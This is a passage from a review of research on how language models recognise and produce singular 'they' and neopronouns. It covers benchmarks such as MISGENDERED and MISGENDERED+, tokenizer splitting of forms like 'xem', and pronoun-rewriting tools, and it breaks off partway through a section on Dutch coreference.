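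In the 2026 study, the best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. The majority vote of participants with some background in language or linguistics was right 86.2% of the time, and only one of the 73 human participants scored higher than Kimi K3. The model made no mistakes on plural *they* and was weakest on the specific singular, so the old pattern remained on a much smaller scale.

These results are not directly comparable with those from WinoNB. Hartmann's instructions explained all three uses, while the older systems received no such explanation. The specific singular category also included people of unknown gender, as in *our lawyer and their trainees*, and Hartmann left out comments that were truly ambiguous. Even so, a model as biased against singular *they* as the 2022 systems could not have scored 94.5%, because the three uses were about equally common.

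Recognising singular *they* is different from predicting it. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) measured which pronoun language models gave the highest probability after sentences such as *The athlete was waiting on the steps*. After a gender-neutral noun, the largest model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ranked *he* as most probable, followed by *she* and then *they*. Choosing *he* in such a sentence is an example of gendering.

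### Swedish, Danish and English

*How Conservative are Language Models?* (Brandl, Cui and Søgaard, 2022) extended the question to Swedish and Danish, which have their own new pronouns. Swedish *hen* can refer to a nonbinary person or to anyone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. Danish speakers can use *de* ("they") or the newer *høn*. The paper also tested *they* and *xe* in English.

"How Conservative are Language Models?" (2022) uses 384 pairs of Swedish sentences from a study of human readers, along with Danish and English translations. The first sentence in each pair mentions a person, such as a 70-year-old who vacuums the living room, and the second refers to that person with a pronoun. The paper calculates the perplexity of each pair using a BERT model for that pair's language.

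Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gave every word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Brandl and colleagues set the perplexity with *he* and *she* to 1 in each language.

They also tested natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the results for XLM-R, the more accurate of the two multilingual models they used.

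| Pronoun | Perplexity (*he*/*she* = 1) | Inference accuracy with original pronouns | Inference accuracy with this pronoun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English *they* | 1.49 | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| English *xe* | 2.37 | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Danish *de* | 1.21 | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| Danish *høn* | 3.35 | 80.2% | 75.5% |
| Swedish *hen* | 1.80 | 78.8% | 78.6% |

The gender-neutral pronouns raised perplexity in all three languages, but a rare word raises perplexity even if the model handles it correctly. Brandl and colleagues therefore also looked at attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on other words when it processes each word. They estimated how much attention could flow between the pronoun and the person it refers to across the model's successive layers.

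In the Swedish model's first layer, attention between the two words had almost no correlation with perplexity for *hen* (0.09). By the last layer the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.65 for *he* and *she*. In English it was 0.33 for *they*, 0.49 for *xe* and 0.28 for the gendered pronouns. Sentences with higher perplexity thus tended to have more attention between the two words, but the correlation does not show whether the model linked them correctly.

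In the model's first layer, the internal representation of the Swedish pronoun *hen* was far from those of the other pronouns, much like that of the word for "book". In later layers, it was close to those of *han* ("he") and *hon* ("she"). The model had apparently learned that *hen* is a similar kind of word, even though it gave *hen* a low probability.

### Why inference suffered less than coreference

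Most of the losses in inference were tiny, about the same size as the change from replacing full stops with exclamation marks. Only *høn* had a clearly larger effect. The losses were larger in coreference. On the English Winogender sentences, the Hugging Face system linked *he* to the right person 43.8% of the time, *she* 42.9%, *they* 27.9% and *xe* 0%. It usually did not recognise *xe* as referring to anyone.

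Brandl and colleagues suggest that inference seldom depends on a particular pronoun. A model can correctly decide whether *Xe bought a red car* implies *Xe bought a car* without knowing what *xe* means. Winogender, however, asks systems to work out whom a pronoun refers to, so a system that does not recognise the pronoun has no basis for an answer.

That is probably the main reason, but the systems differed as well as the tasks. XLM-R was a newer and more general model than the Hugging Face coreference system, so the older technology may explain some of the gap. Danish coreference also declined only slightly, from an F1 of 0.64 with the original pronouns to 0.63 with *de* and 0.62 with *høn*. However, that test scored all references in ordinary texts, so errors on a few pronouns had little effect on the total.

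### How human readers cope

The Swedish sentences came from *Are New Gender-Neutral Pronouns Difficult to Process in Reading?* (Vergoossen, Pärnamets and colleagues, 2020), which tracked the eye movements of 120 people. Readers spent 43 milliseconds longer on the words just after *hen* than on the same words after *he* or *she*. This was less than 1% of the five seconds they took on average to read a pair of sentences. They answered 93% of the comprehension questions correctly, and the pronoun made no difference to their accuracy.

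Brandl and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they describe it as no evidence of greater difficulty. But a delay of 43 milliseconds with no loss of understanding is still very different from a coreference system never resolving *xe*. The comparison with perplexity is less meaningful because they found no meaningful correlation between readers' eye movements and either perplexity or attention, although they had eye-tracking data for only two words per pair.

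The Swedish readers also had an advantage because they all knew *hen*, though two thirds rarely or never came across it in everyday life. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* (Renström, 2025) reports that only about a quarter of American English speakers in a 2022 study knew that *ze* was a nonbinary pronoun. In other research, some readers took *ze* for a misspelling of *he*. English speakers meeting *xe* for the first time might therefore do considerably worse than Swedes reading *hen*.

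People share some of the systems' tendency to read personal *they* as plural. In *People Adapt to Personal Singular They Through Exposure*, Ye and Arnold (2026) told students that a character called Alex uses *they/them*, then played them stories such as *Will gave some water to Alex. Then they put down the batons*, in which *they* could mean Alex or both people. The students chose Alex more often after hearing other stories in which *they* clearly meant one person. This makes Baumler and Rudinger's explanation more plausible, since it shows that exposure changes how people interpret *they*.

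But Ye and Arnold's stories allow both readings, while in WinoNB only one makes sense. A person who prefers the plural can still work out that the dead person is Riley, as the reader who got 96% of the sentences right evidently did, but the 2022 systems could not.

People also find generic *they* easier than personal *they*. Morris, Snedeker and Prasad (2026), in *Distinct ERP signatures for singular "they" and gender violations*, recorded the brain activity of people who were very familiar with singular *they*. After phrases such as *every woman*, the response to *themselves* was close to the response to a matching pronoun. After a name such as *John*, part of the response to *themselves* fell between the responses to *himself* and *herself*. Familiarity seems to remove most, but perhaps not all, of the difficulty.

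### Should systems treat pronouns as an open class?

Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022) argue in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* that language software should treat pronouns as an open class that, like nouns, can gain new members at any time, because more training examples of *they* and *xe* would not help with a pronoun invented later.

Their evidence is the variety of pronouns that people already use or propose. Some people make pronouns from nouns, such as *star/starself*, or from emojis, numbers or their own names. Others alternate between sets or want no pronouns at all. From these practices and from informal conversations with people who use gender-neutral pronouns, Lauscher and colleagues derived five requirements. A system should:

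- not infer a person's gender or pronouns from cues such as the name *John*;
- handle existing pronoun sets, including neopronouns;
- handle new pronouns whenever they appear;
- allow a person to have several pronoun sets, or to change them, even within one text;
- let people state their own pronouns, where the system interacts with them.

They judge that ordinary training on text fails all five. Grouping all the less common pronouns as "other" helps with new words but still involves assumptions about people's identities. They prefer either to replace every pronoun with the same placeholder, so that a system has to use the rest of the sentence, or to add people's stated pronouns after the main training.

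Lauscher and colleagues estimated how much placeholders reduce performance by replacing all the pronouns in the OntoNotes test set, including *I* and *you*. The F1 of a strong coreference system fell from 80.6% to 59.4%, but recovered to 76.4% when they also replaced the pronouns in the training text. The approach therefore lowers F1 by about four points on ordinary text, and they expect a more selective replacement to lower it less.

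The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, though, which is finding the pronouns. OntoNotes already labels them, but in new text a system has to recognise *xe* or *star* as a pronoun before it can replace it, and the systems that Cao and Daumé tested on GICoref detected only 13% of neopronouns. Placeholders also discard information that helps to tell people apart, for example when a text mentions Riley, who goes by *xe*, and Mary, who goes by *she*.

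The linguistic case for treating pronouns as a closed class starts from the fact that a language has only a few of them, and speakers use them constantly and mostly without thinking. Anyone can coin a noun and explain it once, but other people must learn to produce a new pronoun automatically for a particular person. Some grammatical theories also treat gender and number as features built into pronouns, which speakers cannot simply decide to change. Morris and colleagues cite the observation that many people who accept *they* for a specific individual still resist using it with a name. By this reasoning, an invented pronoun should meet more resistance than an established one in a new role.

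Lauscher and colleagues' own data partly support this view. They searched 127 million lines of Reddit text from 2010 to 2021 for words ending in *-self* or *-selves*. *Themself* appeared 24,697 times and *xemself* 24 times, while many pronouns made from nouns appeared only once. In many of the threads with such pronouns, people were discussing the pronouns themselves, and some refused to use them. The data show that people coin new pronouns freely, but not that others adopt them.

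Swedish shows that a closed class of words, such as pronouns, can gain a member. According to Renström, a linguist proposed *hen* in 1966 with little effect. It spread in LGBTQ communities in the early 2010s, became widely known through a children's book in 2012 and entered the Swedish Academy's word list in 2015. *Beyond She and He*, a later review, describes its adoption as successful and reports a dramatic increase in its use. But *hen* was one heavily publicized word, and it took almost fifty years to reach the word list, so it is not evidence that Swedish now accepts new pronouns the way it accepts new nouns.

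Whoever is right about grammar, a system that summarises a text about Riley needs to handle *xe* if Riley uses it, even if a language community adopts only one new pronoun in fifty years. The closed-class view is more useful for predicting what models will learn from text alone. It implies that they should learn new uses of common pronouns much more easily than rare new words. Results so far fit that prediction. Hartmann's best models could usually identify singular *they*, while the models that Tang and colleagues tested were still inconsistent on neopronouns.

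## 2023 to 2025: asking a model to use a person's stated pronouns

A model whose training text rarely includes *xe* could still use the word correctly if the prompt supplies it. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tests this on a large scale. It scores the whole pronoun, even when a model splits it into several pieces, which avoids the vocabulary problem that BERT had in Dev's earlier experiment.

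### How the test works

Each item states a person's pronouns and continues with a short text about that person, with one pronoun missing. Scoring an item takes three steps:

1. Take the form that fits the gap from each of eleven pronoun sets. If the gap needs an object, the candidates include *him*, *her*, *them*, *xem* and *zir*.
2. Calculate the model's loss for each candidate. The loss is higher the less probable the model finds the text with that pronoun in it.
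3. Count the candidate with the lowest loss as the model's answer.

The table shows all five pronoun forms for one person. The statement is always *Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself*, and the last column gives the choices of GPT-J, an openly available model from 2021.

| Form | Text | Right answer | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | *Aamari was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion.* | *xe* | *he* |
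| Object | *Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?* | *xem* | *her* |
| Possessive before a noun | *Aamari published a book. Please go to ___ book signing event next week.* | *xyr* | *their* |
| Possessive on its own | *Aamari takes great photos. The beautiful photo here is ___.* | *xyrs* | *his* |
| Reflexive | *Aamari wants to drive ___ to work...* | *xemself* | *xemself* |

GPT-J got only the reflexive right, and its four errors came from three different pronoun sets.

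The eleven sets are *he*, *she*, *they* and eight neopronouns: *thon*, *e*, *ae*, *co*, *vi*, *xe*, *ey* and *ze*. Hossain and colleagues took the neopronouns from the list in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* but left out those made from nouns, emojis, numbers or names, which they considered too rare. They wrote ten texts for each of the five grammatical forms and combined them with 500 American first names, of which 300 were unisex, 100 typical of women and 100 typical of men. They stated the pronouns in 14 ways, giving two to five of the forms either in a sentence or in brackets after the name. Combining the 50 texts, 500 names, 11 pronoun sets and 14 statements gives about 3.8 million test items.

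The test is easier than real use in two ways. Every candidate is already in the right grammatical form, so a model cannot answer *xem* where *xyr* belongs, and a random guess is right about 9% of the time. The texts also give pronouns for only one person, while later tests add a second person with different pronouns.

### Results in 2023

Hossain and colleagues tested 19 models from seven families: GPT-2 (2019), BART and T5 (2020), GPT-J (2021), OPT and BLOOM (2022), and LLaMA (2023). The largest had 7.1 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models to continue or complete text, but not to follow instructions as chatbots do.

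Without examples, average accuracy was 75.9% for *he* and *she*, 34.2% for *they* and 7.7% for neopronouns. The models did slightly worse than random guessing on neopronouns because they kept choosing familiar words. Among neopronouns, accuracy was highest for *thon* (18.1%) and *xe* (14.1%) and lowest for *vi* (1.0%).

Even the 75.9% overstates how much the models used the stated pronouns, because much of their apparent success on common pronouns came from the person's name. When the stated pronoun was *he*, the models were right 92.1% of the time for men's names but only 34.7% for women's names. When it was *she*, they were right 91.4% of the time for women's names and 44.2% for men's names.

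Grammar explains little of the low score for *they*. The models chose *they* correctly in 24.5% of subject gaps, but only one of the ten texts with a subject gap produces an agreement error like the *they was* in Dev's BERT experiment.

Scores for *they* also varied widely around the average. The smallest version of OPT scored 21.2%, while the largest scored 94.2% and LLaMA-7B scored 92.5%. These two high-scoring models got only 11.9% and 16.5% of the neopronouns right. Their scores for *they* may partly reflect a general preference for the word, since a model that always chose it would score 100% on these items without using the statement.

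The way the prompt stated the pronouns had less effect. Accuracy on neopronouns was 4.8% when the statement gave two forms, such as *xe/xem*, and 9.4% when it gave all five. With only two forms, a model has to produce the possessive *xyr* without being given it, so those items test knowledge of the pronoun set as well as attention to the statement.

### What worked examples changed

Hossain and colleagues then gave three of the models between 2 and 20 solved items in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on neopronouns when the statement gave all five forms.

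| Model | No examples | 6 examples | 20 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 6.7% | 45.4% | 30.5% |
| OPT-6.7B | 11.9% | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 16.5% | 58.1% | 64.7% |

The best result, 64.7% with 20 examples, is for LLaMA-7B alone. The other two models did worse with 20 examples than with 6. Some later papers quote lower figures from the conference proceedings version, which Hossain and colleagues published before adding LLaMA-7B. That version gives averages of 31.0% for *they* and 7.6% for neopronouns, and a best score of 45.4%.

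The researchers chose examples whose names, texts and pronouns differed from those in the test item, so a model filling a gap for *xyr* had not seen *xyr* in the examples. The examples must therefore have improved scores mainly by showing the model that the task was to copy the right form from the statement. This suggests that zero-shot scores were low partly because models that could have used a neopronoun did not treat the statement as an instruction.

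The results for *they* are consistent with this. OPT-6.7B dropped from 94.2% without examples to 69.2% with two, and LLaMA-7B from 92.5% to 66.1%. If both models had started with a strong preference for *they*, examples with a mixture of pronouns would have weakened it.

### The same task for newer models

In July 2025, Tang and colleagues ran an extended version of the test, called MISGENDERED+, on five instruction-following models: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 4 Sonnet from Anthropic, DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek, and Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Turbo from Alibaba. In the table, the first number in each cell is accuracy without examples and the second is accuracy with them.

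| Model | *he* | *she* | *they* | *xe* | *thon* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 → 93.3% | 95.2 → 95.9% | 98.2 → 99.4% | 96.1 → 98.8% | 95.9 → 93.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 → 86.4% | 94.1 → 89.0% | 99.1 → 96.3% | 100 → 100% | 99.8 → 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 → 77.9% | 15.7 → 83.6% | 24.0 → 99.7% | 46.5 → 92.6% | 70.0 → 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 → 80.3% | 86.4 → 85.1% | 94.2 → 98.4% | 71.5 → 97.7% | 78.7 → 89.2% |
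| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 → 76.3% | 88.8 → 80.6% | 64.4 → 79.4% | 55.7 → 74.8% | 49.1 → 48.2% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet scored above 92% on all eight neopronouns without examples, averaging about 97% and 98%. By mid-2025, these two models could almost always use one person's stated neopronoun correctly in a single sentence. The inconsistency that Tang and colleagues report comes almost entirely from the other three models. Without examples, Qwen2.5-72B averaged about 74% on neopronouns, Qwen-Turbo 62% and DeepSeek-V3 31%.

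Examples did not help with every pronoun, although Tang and colleagues write that the examples improved every model. Four of the five models did worse on *he* with examples than without. Qwen-Turbo fell from 73.1% to 54.8% on *co*, one of the pronouns for which the paper's text describes an improvement.

### Following the format or knowing the pronoun

DeepSeek-V3's results are a poor measure of which pronouns it had learned. It was correct only 21% of the time on *he* but 70% of the time on *thon*. Its average for neopronouns was also higher than its average of about 20% for *he*, *she* and *they*. A model that hadn't learned rare words would do worse on neopronouns than on common pronouns, and any model that can write English has learned *he*.

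A few examples then raised its accuracy on *they* from 24.0% to 99.7%. The examples are unlikely to have taught it what *they* means, but they may have shown it what kind of answer to give. In another part of the study, models had to read a pronoun but answer with a single letter instead of producing a pronoun themselves. DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.1% of the time on these questions, second only to GPT-4o.

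The most likely explanation is that, without examples, DeepSeek-V3 often answered in a way the scoring did not accept. For example, it might have rewritten the whole sentence or given the right pronoun in the wrong form. This is a guess, because Tang and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers. They suggest that DeepSeek and Alibaba may have trained their models on less English, but also that the models already have the ability and need context to activate it. The second idea fits DeepSeek-V3 better, since a few examples would not make up for a shortage of English training data.

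The Qwen models had a different problem. Averaged over all eleven pronoun sets, Qwen2.5-72B without examples filled 98.7% of subject gaps correctly, but only 62.0% of gaps for a standalone possessive and 57.2% of gaps for a reflexive. Since it was almost perfect on subjects, it must have been using the stated pronouns, and its errors probably came from choosing the wrong form from the list, such as *xyr* instead of *xyrs*. With examples, it got more than 92% right on both standalone possessives and reflexives.

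Qwen-Turbo had the same weakness, but examples helped it much less. With them, its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 65.6% on reflexives but fell from 91.5% to 75.0% on objects. An explanation based on format alone is less convincing for Qwen-Turbo than for the other four models.

Someone who tells a chatbot that a colleague goes by *xe* will not usually add worked examples, so a model that needs them is less useful. But people don't fill numbered gaps in conversation, so a model that misunderstands that test format might still write good sentences about the colleague. High scores also don't show that a model will use pronouns correctly in practice, since *ProText* (2026) reports high rates of misgendering in long texts even when the pronoun is *they*.

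### How far the 2023 and 2025 results compare

The 7.7% average from 2023 and GPT-4o's 97% come from different set-ups as well as different models. In 2023, the researchers calculated which of eleven candidates a model gave the highest probability. Tang and colleagues prompted the models through their makers' online services and, as far as the paper describes, had them write the answer. Writing is harder in one respect, because the model can produce the wrong form. This may be why subject gaps were the easiest in 2025, although they had been the hardest for neopronouns in 2023, at 3.2%.

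The 2023 average also includes statements that gave only two or three pronoun forms, while Tang and colleagues' prompts gave all five. A closer comparison is LLaMA-7B's result when it was given all five forms. It got 16.5% of neopronouns right, still about 80 points below GPT-4o.

The newer models are also much larger, and their developers trained them to follow instructions. The test cannot separate the two effects. DeepSeek-V3's jump and the earlier gains from examples both suggest that much of the improvement comes from understanding the task, perhaps more than from greater familiarity with neopronouns. The few-shot results are also harder to interpret because Tang and colleagues do not state how many examples they used.

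The test may also have been in the newer models' training data. *MISGENDERED* has been public since June 2023, and the paper prints all 50 texts in full. Tang and colleagues added new texts but do not report separate scores for the old and new ones, which would have been a simple check for this.

Exposure to the test probably had a limited effect. The same text appears with eleven different pronoun sets, so a model that had memorised it would still need the statement of the person's pronouns to know which to use. Having seen the format could help a model, as worked examples do. But DeepSeek-V3 also came out after the test's release, so it may have seen the format too, and it still failed.

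The 2025 paper's comparison with the 2023 study is unreliable. Tang and colleagues write that the 2023 study tested ChatGPT, Alpaca and Flan-T5, and that ChatGPT scored about 75% on less common neopronouns, but none of the three was among the 19 models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

### Inferring gender from pronouns

MISGENDERED+ also adds a reverse task. The model reads a text such as *Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often*, and must decide from the pronouns whether the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. It must answer with one letter. The expected answer is "male" for *he*, "female" for *she* and "non-binary" for any other pronoun.

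Tang and colleagues combined 30 texts with 60 names (20 male, 20 female and 20 neutral) and with each pronoun set, for a total of 19,800 items. That total requires eleven pronoun sets, so the paper's "neopronoun" category must include *they*.

The task is meant to test whether a name can override a pronoun. The table shows how often each model gave the expected answer for four combinations of conflicting name and pronoun.

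| Model | *he*, female name | *she*, male name | *they* or neopronoun, male name | *they* or neopronoun, female name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.7% | 91.5% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 70.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8% | 81.9% | 77.6% | 98.3% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 75.7% | 63.1% | 65.7% | 97.7% |

Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on *he* with a female name, at 41.7%, compared with 98.5% for *he* with a male name. The paper's text reports 95.6% accuracy on clashing combinations. This average is high despite the low score because *they* and the neopronouns make up more than four fifths of the test, and Claude did well on those.

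DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen models did worse on *they* and neopronouns with male names than with female names. They may have answered "male" because of the name, much as the 2023 models tended to choose *he* for men's names. The paper does not report which wrong answers the models gave, which matters for interpreting Claude's errors. If a text refers to someone called Abigail as *he*, the answer "female" would mean that Claude had not used the pronoun, while "non-binary" could be an attempt to reconcile the pronoun with the name. The scoring treats both answers as equally wrong.

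The name categories are also less clear than they appear in the table. Tang and colleagues use Alex as their example of a male name in the prompt, but list it as unisex when they discuss the results. This difficulty is common, and *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critical review of how language researchers use names, calls it an unfounded assumption that some names are unambiguous in gender across languages.

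A more basic objection is that pronouns do not determine gender, as Hossain and colleagues point out in the paper that introduced the original test. Their test measured only whether models use a person's stated pronouns, which doesn't require inferring that person's gender. The new task requires models to infer gender from pronouns, which Hossain and colleagues had warned against.

Survey data suggest that pronouns are not a reliable guide to a person's gender. About two fifths of Gender Census respondents chose *he*, but none were solely a man or solely a woman, so "male" would be wrong for all of them. Many respondents to The Trevor Project's survey combined *they* with *he* or with *she*, so a text may show only one of the pronouns a person uses. A writer may also use *they* because the person's gender is unknown, in which case labelling the person "non-binary" assigns a gender that the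 writer did not state.

The task in the prompt is to name the "most likely" gender, and most people who go by *he* are men, so "male" is a sensible guess if the model has to make one. But Tang and colleagues also argue that programs that summarise texts, moderate content or act as assistants must infer people's gender from their pronouns. A program summarising a text about Alex needs to keep writing *xe*, which it can do without inferring Alex's gender.

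The task is more useful for comparing names than for measuring accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 answered "non-binary" for 99.5% of texts with *they* or a neopronoun when the name was female, and for 70.1% when it was male. The name changed the model's response to the same pronouns, whatever the right answer is. Adding "cannot tell" as a fourth option would keep that comparison without forcing a model to guess.

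## 2021 to 2026: why neopronouns were hard, and attempts at repair

The models that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2023 sometimes used *he* even when the prompt specified *xe/xem/xyr*. A likely cause is that training text contains very few neopronouns. This can affect a model in two ways. A word may appear too rarely for the model to learn how people use it, and the model's tokenizer may split the word into fragments.

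### How *her* stays whole and *xem* comes apart

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before a language model processes it, and the model learns a list of numbers for each piece. Many tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which works on a large sample of text:

1. Split every word into single characters.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, and merge it into one new piece everywhere.
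3. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often tens of thousands of pieces.

The letters *h* and *e* occur together very often, in *he*, *the* and *then*, so they merge early. The pair *he* can then merge with *r* to form *her*, which is common as a word and inside words such as *here*. In *xem*, the letters *e* and *m* may merge because of words such as *member*. But hardly any English word begins with *xem*, so the vocabulary fills up before *x* and *em* can merge.

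*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) lists how the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of openly available models, splits nine sets of neopronouns. The table shows three of these sets next to *she*, with a dot marking each split. The paper spells the possessive *xir* instead of *xyr*.

| Form | *she* | *xe* | *thon* | *ve* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | she | xe | th·on | ve |
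| Object | her | x·em | th·on | ver |
| Possessive before a noun | her | x·ir | th·ons | vis |
| Possessive on its own | hers | x·irs | th·ons | vis |
| Reflexive | her·self | x·ir·self | th·ons·self | vers·elf |

The forms of *he* and *she* average 1.20 pieces each, and those of the neopronouns average 1.87. Splitting is therefore common among neopronouns, but many forms stay whole.

Splitting *xem* into *x* and *em* could hurt meaning because the numbers for *em* reflect every word that contains this piece, while those for *her* come mostly from the pronoun. It could hurt grammar for the same reason. Neither piece alone marks a pronoun or an object form, so the model has to learn that *xem* is both from a combination it rarely sees.

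### Putting *the* before a pronoun

Ovalle and colleagues looked for such grammatical trouble in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extended the *MISGENDERED* items and measured three things:

- accuracy, or how often the model chose the stated pronoun;
- case errors, such as choosing *xem* where the sentence needs *xe*;
- determiner errors, where the model found a sentence like *the fan asked the xem for an autograph* more probable than the same sentence without the extra *the*.

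The smallest model chose *xe* correctly 0.7% of the time. It made case errors in 78.6% of the *xe* items and determiner errors in 85.0%. The largest model was no better, with 0.3% correct, case errors in 76.0% and determiner errors in 92.8%. Size did help with the grammar of familiar pronouns, as case errors on *she* fell from 24.4% in the smallest model to 3.0% in the largest.

Across all the items, models that made more grammatical errors with a pronoun also chose it correctly less often, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.63. This is only weak evidence that bad grammar leads to misgendering, because a model trained on very few examples of *xe* would do badly on all three measures, whether or not the tokenizer split the word.

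### Separating splitting from rarity

To separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity, the researchers took 462,345 Wikipedia biographies containing *he* or *she* and changed the pronouns to *xe* in 10% to 50% of them. They then trained one copy of each model with the original tokenizer and another with what they call pronoun tokenization parity. This adds *xe*, *xem*, *xir* and *xirs* to the vocabulary as whole tokens, like *her*. Both copies were trained on the same text, so a difference between them cannot come from how often *xe* appeared.

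They also tried retraining only the word-piece layer, which holds a list of numbers for each piece, and left the rest of the model fixed. They reasoned that the model had already learned how English pronouns behave and only had to learn that *xem* is one. The table shows the smallest model's results when 10% of the biographies used *xe*.

| Further training | *xe* correct | *he* correct | *she* correct | *xe* case errors | *xe* determiner errors |
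| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7% | 96.8% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Whole model, original pieces | 14.5% | 89.6% | 86.1% | 60.0% | 89.5% |
| Whole model, parity | 37.8% | 94.8% | 83.5% | 56.9% | 27.0% |
| Word-piece layer, original pieces | 16.8% | 86.5% | 72.9% | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Word-piece layer, parity | 53.6% | 85.0% | 72.2% | 60.5% | 34.8% |

Parity more than doubled accuracy on *xe* when the researchers retrained the whole model, and more than tripled it when they retrained only the word-piece layer. It also eliminated most of the determiner errors. Case errors fell much less, from 60.0% to 56.9% with the whole model retrained. Keeping the pronouns as whole pieces seems to have helped the model treat *xem* as a pronoun, but not choose the right form for each grammatical role.

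Using *xe* in more of the training biographies did not make up for the splitting. When the whole model was retrained with the original pieces, accuracy was 14.5% with *xe* in a tenth of the biographies and 14.1% with *xe* in half. The best result for this model was 58.4%, from parity and word-piece training with *xe* in half the biographies. The paper's summary compares that figure with the 14.1%, but the two runs differ in both the pieces and the part of the model retrained. With word-piece training in both runs, accuracy was 18.5% with the original pieces and 58.4% with parity.

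Parity also helped the larger models. In the largest one, accuracy on *xe* rose from 17.9% with the original pieces to 45.0% with parity when the researchers retrained the whole model. Effects on other pronouns varied. In that model, accuracy on *he* rose from 78.5% to 84.7%, while accuracy on *she* fell from 66.6% to 56.5%. In the smallest model's best run for *xe*, accuracy fell by 19 points on *he* and 13 on *she*. Retraining the whole of the largest model also lowered its score on a test of school science questions from 32.2% to about 25%, though most of that loss also occurred when it was retrained with the original pieces.

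The researchers tested only *xe*. Their method would need new vocabulary entries and more training for every other set of pronouns, so it doesn't help with newly coined ones. Splitting and rarity are also not fully separate causes, since the tokenizer splits *xem* only because it is rare.

### Rewriting *he* and *she* as *they*

Training text with the right pronouns is easy to make only if a program can swap pronouns reliably. Two groups built such programs for singular *they* in 2021. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example *His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up*, which should become *Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up*. The program has to change *grows* but not *is*, whose subject is *dream*. It also has to decide whether *her* becomes *them* or *their*.

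Sun and colleagues first wrote an algorithm that replaces a fixed set of words and uses a grammatical analysis to find the verbs whose subject is *he* or *she*. To choose between *them* and *their*, it keeps the version with the lower perplexity under the language model GPT-2. They ran the algorithm on 15 million Wikipedia sentences and trained a neural model on the resulting pairs, so nobody had to write examples by hand.

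They scored both on 500 sentences by word error rate, the number of word changes still needed to reach the correct version, divided by the number of words in that version. Leaving the sentences unchanged gives 12.4%. The algorithm scored 0.63% and the neural model 0.99%, equal to about 5% and 8% of the changes the original sentences needed. Nearly half of the neural model's mistakes involved spaces, emojis and other symbols. Both made more mistakes on sentences about women, partly because of *her*.

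*NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) used a similar two-step method with 2.3 million Reddit sentences. Here the neural model outperformed the rules it had learned from. The rules turned *He's worked* into *They are worked*, for instance, but the neural model usually avoided such errors. Its word error rate was 0.02% on Reddit comments, 0.18% on film subtitles and zero on the 3,167 artificial sentences of an extended WinoBias.

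General models can now rewrite sentences in gender-neutral language from a prompt. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to write neutral versions of several thousand sentences. On 100 hand-checked sentences, the best prompt was right 96% of the time, and most errors came from neutralising too much.

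The 2021 rewriters turn every *he* and *she* in a sentence into *they*, including those of people who go by *he* or *she*, and neither program can produce a neopronoun. These problems limit them more than inaccuracy does. Sun and colleagues avoided the first problem by leaving out sentences with more than one person, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues left choosing whose pronouns to change to future work.

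### Swapping pronouns or removing them

*Transforming Dutch* (Van Boven, Du and Nguyen, 2024) directly compares two ways to use altered text. Nonbinary Dutch speakers have increasingly adopted the pronouns *hen* (possessive *hun*) and *die* (possessive *diens*) since a community vote in 2016. Both words were already common, with *hen* meaning "them" and *die* meaning "that" or "who". Van Boven and colleagues trained a coreference system on 861 documents, none of which used either word as a pronoun for one person.

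They made four copies of the test documents and changed all the third-person singular pronouns in each copy to a different set. They also replaced names with codes and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so that only the pronouns differed between the copies.

The usual F1 score fell only slightly, from 51.3% with *hij* ("he") to 48.4% with *die*. Van Boven and colleagues therefore introduced a pronoun score, the percentage of third-person singular pronouns that the system links to at least one correct earlier mention. Suppose a text mentions Raven and continues *they asked their roommate*, and a system misses *they* but links *their* to Raven. The pronoun score is 50%, while F1 in the researchers' example is still about 86%. On the Dutch test documents, the pronoun score was 88.4% for *hij* and 57.5% for *die*, a gap of about 31 points, compared with about three for F1.

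The first repair replaced the pronouns in the training documents with *hen* in half of the documents and *die* in the other half. The second used the placeholder idea from *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, replacing every third-person pronoun with a tag for subject, object or possessive. The researchers tried each repair by training a system from scratch and by continuing to train the existing one. The table shows pronoun scores, and its last column covers six rarer Dutch neopronouns that were not in any system's training data.

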